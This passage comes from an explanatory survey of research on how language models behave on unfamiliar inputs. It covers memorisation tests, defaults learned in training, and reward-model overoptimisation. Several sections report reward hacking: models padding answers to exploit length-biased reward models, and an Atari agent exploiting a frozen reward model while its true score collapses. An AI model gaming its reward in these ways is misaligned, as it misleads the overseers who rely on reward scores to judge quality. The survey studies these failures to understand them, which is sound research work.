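The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order, so swapping the two models here gives about 1.03 nats instead. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so small changes can add up to a large total in a long answer.

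A large value shows that training changed the model's behaviour on that prompt, whether or not the prompt was familiar. A small value on an unfamiliar prompt means only that the later training changed the earlier response little.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used KL divergence to investigate why Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, became more accurate on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even when it was trained by reinforcement learning with random rewards. The model's outputs on MATH-500 changed less during training than its outputs on newly generated arithmetic, where random rewards brought no reliable improvement. Under random rewards, the similarity in wording between answers before and after training was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues conclude that training had mainly helped the model retrieve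 answers it had already memorised. This conclusion needs separate evidence that the model had seen MATH-500 before, because competition problems also differ from long sums in other ways.

### When the training data are secret

Developers rarely publish everything they trained on. Hofmann and colleagues note that even if they did, it would be unclear which distribution to compare an input with, because training has several phases that use different data. Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own monitor, though its underlying model may still have been pretrained on similar conversations. For a finished model, researchers can instead test whether it recalls a particular text.

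Wu and colleagues gave the model only the first part of each benchmark problem and let it continue. They checked whether it reproduced the missing words exactly and whether its continuation contained the correct answer to the full problem. One problem, cut at 40 per cent, began "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". A general Qwen2.5 model correctly continued by asking whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, then gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, invented a different question about divisors.

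The next table shows the results when the models received the first 60 per cent of each problem. LiveMathBench is a newer benchmark, and the version used dates from May 2025, after both models were released.

| Model and benchmark | Completed exactly | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
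| Llama 3.1 8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math completed 39.2 per cent of MATH-500 problems exactly when given only 40 per cent of each problem's text. This is hard to explain unless the problems were in its training data. Failure to complete a problem is much weaker evidence that the problem lies far from the training data, because a model might have seen a reworded copy, or hundreds of similar problems, and still be unable to reproduce the original wording.

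In a related test, described in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) hid one wrong option from each multiple-choice question and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess it. The question and its correct answer seldom determine the exact wording of a wrong option, so a correct guess suggests memorisation. All three models guessed correctly far more often on established benchmarks than on newly written questions. They still guessed a few of the new options, which Islam and colleagues attribute to patterns in the lists, such as a regular sequence of numbers. A success rate above zero therefore doesn't prove memorisation without new questions for comparison.

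### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

A question's difficulty doesn't determine how familiar it is to a model. The training data may include a hard competition problem with its solution, but not an easy sum that nobody has written down before. Error rates alone can't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, so a high unfamiliarity score may only mean that a question is hard.

Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems vary in difficulty even though all of them are new. A program generated random expressions with between 1 and 20 steps, 1,000 for each length. In the standard chat format, the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models gradually fell as the number of steps rose. Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, so the errors alone don't show that longer expressions were further from the training data. They may be to some extent, since long expressions are probably rarer in ordinary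 text.

Matched pairs hold difficulty constant and vary familiarity. Suppose a model solves 90 per cent of easy published problems and 88 per cent of equally easy new ones, but 60 per cent of hard published problems and only 35 per cent of equally hard new ones. Novelty then lowers the score by 2 points on easy problems and 25 on hard ones. Testing only the published problems would make the fall from 90 to 60 look entirely due to difficulty, and would hide the fact that the model's score on hard problems depended on having seen them. Other pairs match a real fact with a fictitious one in the same form.

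Two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are the closest to a matched pair in Wu and colleagues' data. Their test sets include 30 problems from each year, and the 2025 competition took place after Qwen2.5's release. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was shown the first 80 per cent of each problem and completed 17 of the 2024 problems exactly, but only 5 from 2025. Llama 3.1 8B completed 4 from 2024 and 3 from 2025. Llama's results give a rough idea of how guessable the endings were, and they differ by only one problem, so guessability can't easily explain why Qwen completed 12 fewer. Measuring the effect on accuracy would require the same comparison with complete problems, and evidence that the two years were equally hard.

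## Training experiments on unfamiliar questions and tasks

To test whether past reward shapes a default response, researchers need to change the reward, keep the rest of training the same, and see whether the model's answers to unfamiliar questions change. Kang and colleagues ran this experiment in 2024 on a small Llama model. Other researchers have seen models fall back on familiar patterns after training that used no reward. Their results support the claim that models revert, but can't show that reward is the cause. Three studies from 2026 do use reward. In these studies, the model has learned several ways of answering, and the researchers look at which one reinforcement learning selects.

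### Changing the labels

Kang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a pretrained model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They split the finetuning questions into familiar and unfamiliar groups using their unfamiliarity score. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if its score was above 0.36, which means the pretrained model gave the correct option a probability below about 0.7. A TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of the model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. They then varied what the model learned to say in response to the unfamiliar questions.

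Kang and colleagues' supervised finetuning experiments used target answers but no reward. For MMLU, half the finetuning questions were familiar and half unfamiliar. One version of the data had equal numbers of A, B, C and D as targets in both halves. In a second version, the targets in the unfamiliar half were split evenly between B and C. On familiar test questions, both finetuned models favoured the correct option. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25 per cent for each option, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C. They plotted the test questions separately by correct answer, so the drift towards B and C can't be due to those options being right more often.

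For TriviaQA, one model learned the true answer to every finetuning question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model learned to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar finetuning questions, and it gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar.

To check whether that second result only reflected how often "I don't know" appeared in the data, Kang and colleagues trained another model with the same number of "I don't know" labels, spread at random over familiar and unfamiliar questions. This model's answers did not vary with familiarity, so the default depended on which questions carried the label.

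### Changing the reward

For reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. They compared their two reward schemes. Both give +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but abstaining scores −3 in one scheme and 0 in the other. On TriviaQA, the model could abstain by saying "I don't know".

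On familiar questions, models trained under either reward favoured the correct answer. On unfamiliar ones, they increasingly guessed if training had deducted 3 points for abstaining, and increasingly abstained if it had deducted none. The runs differed only in the reward for abstaining, so the difference is hard to attribute to anything else. This result links the models' default response to reward more directly than any of the supervised results do.

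The MMLU comparison is somewhat easier to interpret than the TriviaQA one. When abstaining scores −3, a random guess on MMLU scores 1.25 points more on average, so the incentive to guess is strong. On TriviaQA, where questions are open-ended, a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right scores −2.95 on average, only 0.05 more than abstaining. The TriviaQA runs also penalised movement away from the starting model, which had learned to answer 60 per cent of the time, so some of the guessing may have been left over from that model. The MMLU runs had no such penalty, and their starting model had learned to abstain half the time.

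In both cases the starting model could already abstain, so it only had to learn when abstaining was worthwhile. The experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning alone would have produced abstention. Each model also trained on a single kind of question. A general-purpose model learns from many tasks with different rewards, and an unfamiliar question might not clearly belong to any of those tasks.

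### Fallbacks without any reward

Models can have default behaviors before any finetuning. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models write when they run out of facts and identified three fallbacks: repeating earlier text word for word, producing degenerate text that follows a fixed pattern or rephrases what the model has already written, and hallucinating false but plausible statements.

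Ivgi and colleagues wrote 95 questions with at most 15 correct answers each, then prompted models to list up to 25 answers. One prompt introduced a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. Other prompts were about people who don't exist, such as a manga artist named Haru Tanemura.

The cleanest comparison is between the Pythia models, which come in eight sizes and had the same training data. Larger models gave more correct answers, but they also invented more answers and repeated themselves less. On questions about made-up names, the share of invented answers rose from about 15 per cent in models with under a billion parameters to over 30 per cent in larger ones. None of the Pythia models abstained. Longer pretraining had a similar effect. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter model mostly repeated itself, and with further training it gave more correct answers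 and more invented ones.

Models also tended to move from correct facts to hallucinations and eventually to repetition within a single answer, as a list went on. Sampling each token according to its probability, instead of always choosing the most likely one, reduced repetition but increased hallucination. A model's fallback depends on its size, how far it is into the answer and how the user samples from it.

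The prompts probably contributed, because a pretrained model is trained to continue text, and a numbered list introduced as having 25 items is unlikely to stop after five. But models still invented facts when Ivgi and colleagues also tried prompts that set no length and showed the model how to abstain.

Instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, generally repeated themselves less and made up more facts than their pretrained versions. Llama 3 70B was an exception, because after instruction tuning it more often stopped early or changed the subject, although a slightly larger share of the facts it gave were false. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reward, because instruction tuning changes many things at once. The pretrained models' results show that a default behavior can arise from next-token prediction alone.

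Both 2024 studies used models that recalled facts and gave fairly direct answers. The studies came before developers widely used reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains of reasoning. Later studies also test the reasoning steps themselves and how reinforcement learning affects which of its known methods a model uses.

### Reasoning steps copied from training

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before giving its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning still works on problems that differ from the training data. They trained models from scratch on an artificial puzzle, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The training used next-token prediction and no reward.

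The puzzle consists of a short string of letters and a list of operations. F1 shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so A becomes N. F2 moves the first letter to the end. In the standard version, the model applies two operations in order, writing down the intermediate string and then the answer.

One model was trained only on problems that applied F1 and then F2. When given HUSP and told to apply F1 twice, it correctly wrote UHFC after the first step. Applying F1 again would give HUSP, but the model wrote F2 instead and answered HFCU. It ignored the instruction and carried out the sequence from its training almost perfectly.

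The same habit can produce correct answers. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 got every answer right when tested on F2 followed by F1, but its intermediate steps were all wrong. A verifier that checked only the answer would have marked every response correct. When Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test with a third operation, for which the order matters, the model got no answers right.

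The table shows how often each model's output matched the correct one exactly.

| Problems in the test | Trained from scratch | LLaMA3-8B, finetuned | Qwen3-14B, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One familiar operation and one new | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New operations only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

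Failure on an operation the model has never seen is unsurprising. The second row is more informative because the model had practised both operations. When tested on F2 applied twice, the model trained from scratch got the intermediate step right every time but the final answer right only 0.01 per cent of the time.

Length had a similar effect. Models trained on four-letter strings solved every four-letter problem but none with two, three, five or six letters. Given IGLLQ and told to apply F1 and then F2, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. The missing D made the answer four letters long, like the training strings. Training on text of more varied lengths improved these results.

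To test changes of format, Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Inserting a meaningless token hurt performance most. At a noise level of 5 per cent, the finetuned LLaMA3-8B still got 32.3 per cent of problems exactly right and Qwen3-14B got 10.0 per cent, but both were close to zero at 30 per cent noise. Some of these edits changed the problem as well as its format. Deleting one of two operation names, for example, turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem.

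Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on the average loss on new inputs:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_train is the average loss on n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss. Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It allows the loss to rise as the distributions move apart but doesn't imply that it will, so the evidence for brittleness has to come from the experiments. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the middle term is already as large as B, so the formula gives no information about tests made up entirely of unseen combinations, where Δ is 1.

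Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. They offer this as evidence that results from small models trained on a letter puzzle may also apply to large language models. Larger models did better on problems close to the training data but failed in much the same way on more distant ones. The table also includes two finetuned models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, that had ordinary pretraining.

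This is a good reply to the objection about size, but it doesn't fully answer the concern about narrow training. Finetuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples of one kind of puzzle. That much repetition could have taught the models to ignore variations in the instructions. The experiment doesn't show how a large model trained on many kinds of reasoning would respond if someone explained F1 and F2 in the prompt.

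Finetuning on a small amount of data with the new combinations, about 0.015 per cent of the total, was generally enough to fix the failures. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that only slightly widens what the model can do. Under a provisional test proposed by Shah and colleagues, such quick improvement would instead suggest that the model was already capable but had defaulted to the wrong procedure. On either interpretation, the model reverted to a trained pattern, but the results are evidence of poor generalisation rather than of any effect of reward.

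### Choosing between known methods

Reinforcement learning can't reward an answer the model never produces, so its effect should depend on what the model could already do. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this in *Select and Improve* by controlling which methods a model learned before reinforcement learning began.

The task was arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 10. Arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers to make the model's existing knowledge of arithmetic less useful. In evaluation problems, the model was given a starting number and a series of operations and had to find the result. In inversion problems, it was given the result and had to find the starting number.

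Suppose adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3 modulo 11. Solving backward undoes the operations, starting with the last, so 3 − 1 = 2, and 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. Solving forward applies the operations to an unknown x to get x + 4 = 3, then solves for x. Both methods work on evaluation and inversion problems, but forward solving is easier for evaluation and backward solving is easier for inversion.

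Krishnamurthy and colleagues finetuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on problems with two to five operations. The worked solutions for each copy were all forward, all backward or a random mixture of the two. They then trained the copies with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations, rewarding only a correct final answer. The table gives accuracy on new problems with six to nine operations.

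| Solutions in finetuning | Problem type | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 94.1% |

The model that knew only forward solving did little better on inversion problems than random guessing, which is right about 9 per cent of the time when there are 11 numbers to choose from. Reinforcement learning barely changed its accuracy. The model had no better method for the reward to strengthen, and it didn't develop one.

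The model that knew both methods learned within about 40 training steps to match each method to the right kind of problem, even when 90 per cent of the training problems were evaluation problems. In that case, about 90 per cent of its solutions were forward, but it still solved inversion problems backward, with nearly perfect overall accuracy. This counts against a simple version of the reward claim, in which reinforcement learning makes a model apply its most frequently rewarded method to everything. But inversion problems still made up a tenth of the training set, so the experiment doesn't show which method the model would use on an unfamiliar kind of problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models trained with reinforcement learning converged on a single output format that was not always the best one.

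Reinforcement learning on easier problems sometimes reduced accuracy on harder ones. When it used only problems with two to five operations, accuracy on the longer problems fell from 57.0 to 48.0 per cent for the forward-only model and from 24.5 to 18.4 per cent for the backward-only model. The model that could use both methods improved from 47.0 to 60.0 per cent, mainly because it got better at choosing between them.

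Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw reinforcement learning produce a new method. In a related experiment, reinforcement learning taught a model to solve longer chains of linked problems only if finetuning had included some short chains. They acknowledge that other researchers have reported new abilities after longer training, and that one study found reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills it had learned separately. Their own runs lasted at most 1,000 steps on a single small model, so they can't rule out that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities.

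### Formatting before reasoning

Reward can increase through changes that have little to do with solving the problem. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as it trained on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, such as one that responds to the start of a new paragraph. Only a few features are active at once. They trained one autoencoder on activity from the original model and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

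The features that grew stronger mostly corresponded to arithmetic symbols, the marks around formulas and breaks between steps. Features related to the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker. About 86 per cent of the total strengthening occurred in the first 50 training steps, while reasoning improved more slowly.

Du and colleagues graded each answer both strictly, requiring the correct answer inside the wrapper used in training (fixed formatting that marks the final answer), and leniently, ignoring the wrapper. Brief reinforcement learning raised strict accuracy from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent but changed lenient accuracy much less. Most of the early improvement therefore came from formatting answers so the grader could read them.

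They then tried to reproduce this gain without reinforcement learning by artificially strengthening the same features in the original model. Strict accuracy rose to 19.2 per cent. The model used the wrapper in 60.0 per cent of its answers, compared with 9.2 per cent originally and 53.3 per cent after reinforcement learning. Strengthening random features did not produce the same peak. This is good evidence that the formatting features caused the gain.

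Another 2,000 training steps also raised lenient accuracy in mathematics from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. Du and colleagues checked whether such gains involved problems the original model could never solve. They used a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found 29 problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning when always choosing the most likely token, but got right afterwards. Given 64 random attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5 per cent, so most of these successes were not rare accidents.

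These results support the view that reinforcement learning often makes existing successful answers more frequent. They show that the reward shaped the model's usual way of writing answers, but not that this style became a default on unfamiliar questions, because Du and colleagues did not vary how familiar the questions were. Some of the 29 problems may also have been in the model's training data, since Wu and colleagues found evidence that a larger Qwen2.5 mathematics model had memorised MATH-500, a different set of problems.

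### Cues that identify the training data

Reward can also select a response to inputs that never appear in training. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model in which they could observe this directly. They started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small Google model, and a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared with one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the questions were the same under both labels.

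Supervised finetuning taught the model two patterns of behaviour, which the researchers named Alice and Bob. In the Alice pattern, the model correctly answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while in the Bob pattern it does the opposite. The model begins each response with the name of the pattern it is following. After finetuning, it followed each pattern about half the time.

Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers. The model began to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the original Gemma model's 65 per cent. When the same questions were labelled B, its accuracy fell from 40 per cent to zero. Training on questions labelled B had the opposite effect. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution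 Shift*, an abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, describes the same mechanism and fall to zero.

A simplified mathematical model explains this. Suppose a language model chooses pattern i with probability wᵢ, and training can change these probabilities but not the patterns themselves. If pattern i earns an average reward of rᵢ on the training questions, the model's average reward is

J = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ

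Let wᵢ be proportional to e^ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is a number that training adjusts. Following the gradient of J then gives

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − J)

If Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns 0, and each has a probability of 0.5, then the expected reward J is 0.3. Alice's η rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if this continues, any pattern that earns less than the best one has a probability that approaches zero. This happens regardless of how the pattern would have performed on other questions.

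They also prove a result about ties. If patterns i and j both earn the highest reward r*, the difference between their η values changes at the rate

(wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − J)

This is positive whenever pattern i is already more common and some weaker pattern remains in use. When two patterns earn the same reward, the more common one therefore increases its lead during training. In the coin example, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The simplified model suggests that whichever was more common early on would have had an advantage, but it doesn't explain why one was more common to begin with.

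In the Alice and Bob experiment, reward under one label affected the model's behaviour under another, unrewarded label. Refusal never earned any reward, but it became more common on questions labelled B because finetuning had paired it with answering questions labelled A. This differs from the original hypothesis, in which the model reuses a high-reward response on an unfamiliar input. The science questions were also familiar, and the model had already seen both labels in finetuning.

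The result held in several variations, including one with a much larger model, Gemma 3 27B, and others that replaced the artificial labels with two different sets of questions. In a larger version with 20 patterns and six labels, training on three of the labels raised accuracy on those three to about 60 per cent and lowered it to zero on the others. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their construction as artificial and don't claim that ordinary models contain such neatly separated patterns.

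Another version used years as labels. In the finetuning data, 80 per cent of examples followed a pattern of answering questions labelled up to 2024 and refusing later ones. Another 15 per cent used a cutoff of 2025, and the remaining 5 per cent used 2026. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025 rewarded the 2025 and 2026 patterns equally, but the model then followed the 2025 pattern 81 per cent of the time. This fits the result about ties, since the 2025 pattern had been three times as common as the 2026 pattern in the finetuning data. After further training on questions labelled 2026, the model followed the 2026 pattern 96 per cent of the time. It still refused every question labelled 2027, because every pattern it had learned involved refusing them.

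## Reward models that misjudge unfamiliar answers

In the reinforcement learning experiments described so far, the reward was accurate because a program compared each answer with a stored correct one. Many requests have no stored answer, so developers use a reward model instead, which can also receive unfamiliar inputs. Even when the prompts are ordinary, the language model may start to produce answers unlike any the reward model learned from. Training then reinforces the answers that the reward model scores too highly.

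### How training leaves the reward model's data behind

When a reward model has learned from human comparisons, the scores r_A and r_B that it gives to answers A and B imply a probability that people prefer A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a reward model gives answer A a score of 3 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts an 88 per cent chance that people prefer A. Training on people's comparisons of answers constrains only the differences between scores, as Liu, Xu and colleagues explain in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). If an answer resembles nothing in the comparisons, its score depends on how the reward model extrapolates.

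Suppose people comparing a new model's answers usually prefer the longer one, because it contains more information. The reward model learns to add points for length. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, and the longest tend to score highest even if the extra sentences are padding, so training makes long answers more likely. In the next round, more of the answers are longer than anything in the comparison data, but the reward model still adds points for length, so training keeps making answers longer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use length as an example of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and mention other experiments in which optimised models gave very long answers when a short one would have been better.

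More comparisons help, but they can't cover every possible answer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ sequences of just three tokens. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that even a slight rewording produces a sequence the reward model has probably never seen, which may help explain why small changes of wording can shift scores substantially.

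An early demonstration comes from Atari games, where researchers could compare a reward model's scores with the real ones. Leike and colleagues reproduce a 2018 result by Ibarz and colleagues, who froze their best fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's scores for the agent kept rising, but the agent's actual game score eventually plummeted. Because the reward model was frozen, new human feedback could not close the loopholes the agent found. Leike and colleagues therefore recommend collecting feedback throughout training, so that the reward model also learns from the agent's latest behaviour.

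### Overoptimisation curves

To measure this effect in language models, Gao and colleagues needed ratings for a very large number of answers. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised language models to score well on the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. A developer who saw only the proxy score would have thought the model was still improving.

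They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. The gold scores closely followed the curves

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

R_bon(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the average gold score, set to 0 for the starting model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that model. α describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly that benefit disappears. Both are fitted to the data separately for each of the two methods.

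For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and returns to 0 when d is about 7.4. After that it is negative, which means the model is worse than it was before training. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

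Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More comparison data generally helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It only made the trained model stop moving away from the starting model earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

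Ordinary random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores would then select partly for noise, but the gold score would still rise, on average by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers moving outside the proxy's training data, where its scores no longer reflect quality. They infer this from the curves and did not measure how unfamiliar each answer was. Noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall.

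The curves also suggest how much fresh feedback might help. If developers divide training into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the predicted final score is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the earlier example, using four stages instead of one would raise the predicted score at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to about 3.2. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up across stages. The prediction can't hold for arbitrarily large k, since the predicted score would rise without limit.

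The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the amount of comparison data limits useful optimisation. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters and its proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. The attainable gold score is roughly proportional to

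√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. When K is small, allowing more movement helps. Once K exceeds log M, only more data can raise the limit, and it does so slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, but raises the attainable score by only about 41 per cent.

Studies with gold models take the true score from another reward model, so they can't show what happens when the labels themselves differ from what people want, for example because raters prefer answers that merely look correct.

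### Accuracy and confidence on shifted answers

Overoptimisation curves show the result of the whole training loop. Researchers can study the reward model's part separately by changing its input text, without training a language model. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, using an openly available reward model trained partly on human comparisons of summaries. Each test consisted of a text and two summaries, and the reward model was right if it gave the higher score to the summary that people preferred.

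The tests measured accuracy and calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. If a reward model is 80 per cent confident on each of 100 comparisons, it should get about 80 right. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, computed after grouping comparisons by confidence. The original tests were in English. For the shifted tests, a translation program converted the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German. The table gives averages over the three languages.

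| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts had little effect on accuracy, but translating the summaries removed about 30 per cent of the reward model's advantage over guessing. This difference matters for reinforcement learning because training changes the answers but not the prompts.

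LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random to vary the size of the shift. Accuracy fell as they changed more words, and again fell further when the changes were in the summaries. When they changed a few words, accuracy dropped faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. When they changed many, confidence dropped enough to make calibration better than on the original summaries. The most misleading scores therefore came from answers that were only moderately unfamiliar. A language model that changes gradually during training is likely to produce such answers early on.

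The reward model's accuracy held up surprisingly well even when the prompts were completely random. This suggests that it scored the summaries largely without reference to the texts they were meant to summarise. If so, a fluent summary of the wrong text might still score well.

The random changes are a flawed test because, once most of the words in two summaries are random, one may no longer be better than the other, and the human preference means little. LeVine and colleagues say they don't consider such changes representative of any real shift. They also tested only one reward model, but Liu and colleagues' survey of later work similarly concludes that many reward models, particularly those that output only a score without a written critique, still do badly on new subjects, difficulty levels and reasoning formats.

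To detect the shifts, LeVine and colleagues computed an energy score from the reward model's two outputs:

E = −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂)

The AUROC was 0.63 for translated prompts, 0.73 for translated summaries and 0.77 when both were translated. At a cut-off where 95 per cent of the English examples passed as familiar, so did about 71 per cent of examples with only the prompt or only the summary translated, and 60 per cent of those with both translated.

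This score seems particularly unsuited to catching exploitation, because higher rewards r₁ and r₂ lower the energy and make the input appear more familiar. If the reward model greatly overrates a bad answer, the detector will tend to treat that answer as very familiar.

### Why overestimates do more harm

Reward models also have default predictions for unfamiliar inputs, and their training data determine those defaults. In their finetuning study, Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Half of the familiar training examples were correct, but the unfamiliar ones were all correct for one model and all incorrect for another. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether or not the answers were right.

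A reward model that defaults to high scores for unfamiliar answers is more dangerous than one that defaults to low scores. Suppose a model can give any of ten answers to a question, nine worth 1 point and one worth −1. If the reward model gives the bad answer 2 points and scores the others correctly, training will make the bad answer more common. If it instead gives one of the good answers −2, training will make that answer less common, but eight others are just as good. Underestimates do harm mainly when they affect the only good answer, or a new and better way of answering that training needs to encourage.

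For long answers such as biographies, Kang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to individual facts, each worth +2 if true and −3 if false. If a reward model scores a false birthplace as true, including it adds 2 points, so training encourages the model to invent more birthplaces. If it scores a true birthplace as false, the model learns to leave it out, which makes the biography less informative but adds no new mistake.

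They used this idea to build what they call conservative reward models, which give low scores to unfamiliar content. They had a finetuned version of Llama 2 7B write biographies and plot summaries, then scored each text with FActScore, an automated fact-checking system that looks up sources. The reward model, also based on Llama 2 7B, learned from these scores. Because both models had the same pretraining, they were unfamiliar with mostly the same topics. The writing model mostly produced false statements on those topics, so the reward model learned to associate unfamiliar topics with low scores.

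For comparison, a standard reward model was trained on texts by GPT-3.5, which had learned many facts that Llama 2 7B hadn't. These texts often earned high scores for true statements that the reward model could not check, so it learned to score unfamiliar statements highly. When tested on Llama's writing, it greatly overestimated the scores on unfamiliar topics, while the conservative reward model did not.

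The table gives the share of true facts in the resulting texts. Both reinforcement learning runs started from the model in the first column and differed only in the reward model.

| Task | Supervised finetuning only | With standard reward model | With conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The models trained with the two reward models stated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model stated fewer false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the model with only supervised finetuning described a yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. After training with the conservative reward model, it described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

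The conservative reward model may also have benefited from a smaller distribution shift, because it was trained on texts by the same base model whose answers it would later score, while the standard one was trained on texts by GPT-3.5. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this and how much came from the lower default reward. FActScore supplied both the training labels and the final measurements, so any mistakes it makes consistently could have affected both.

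### Gibberish with high scores

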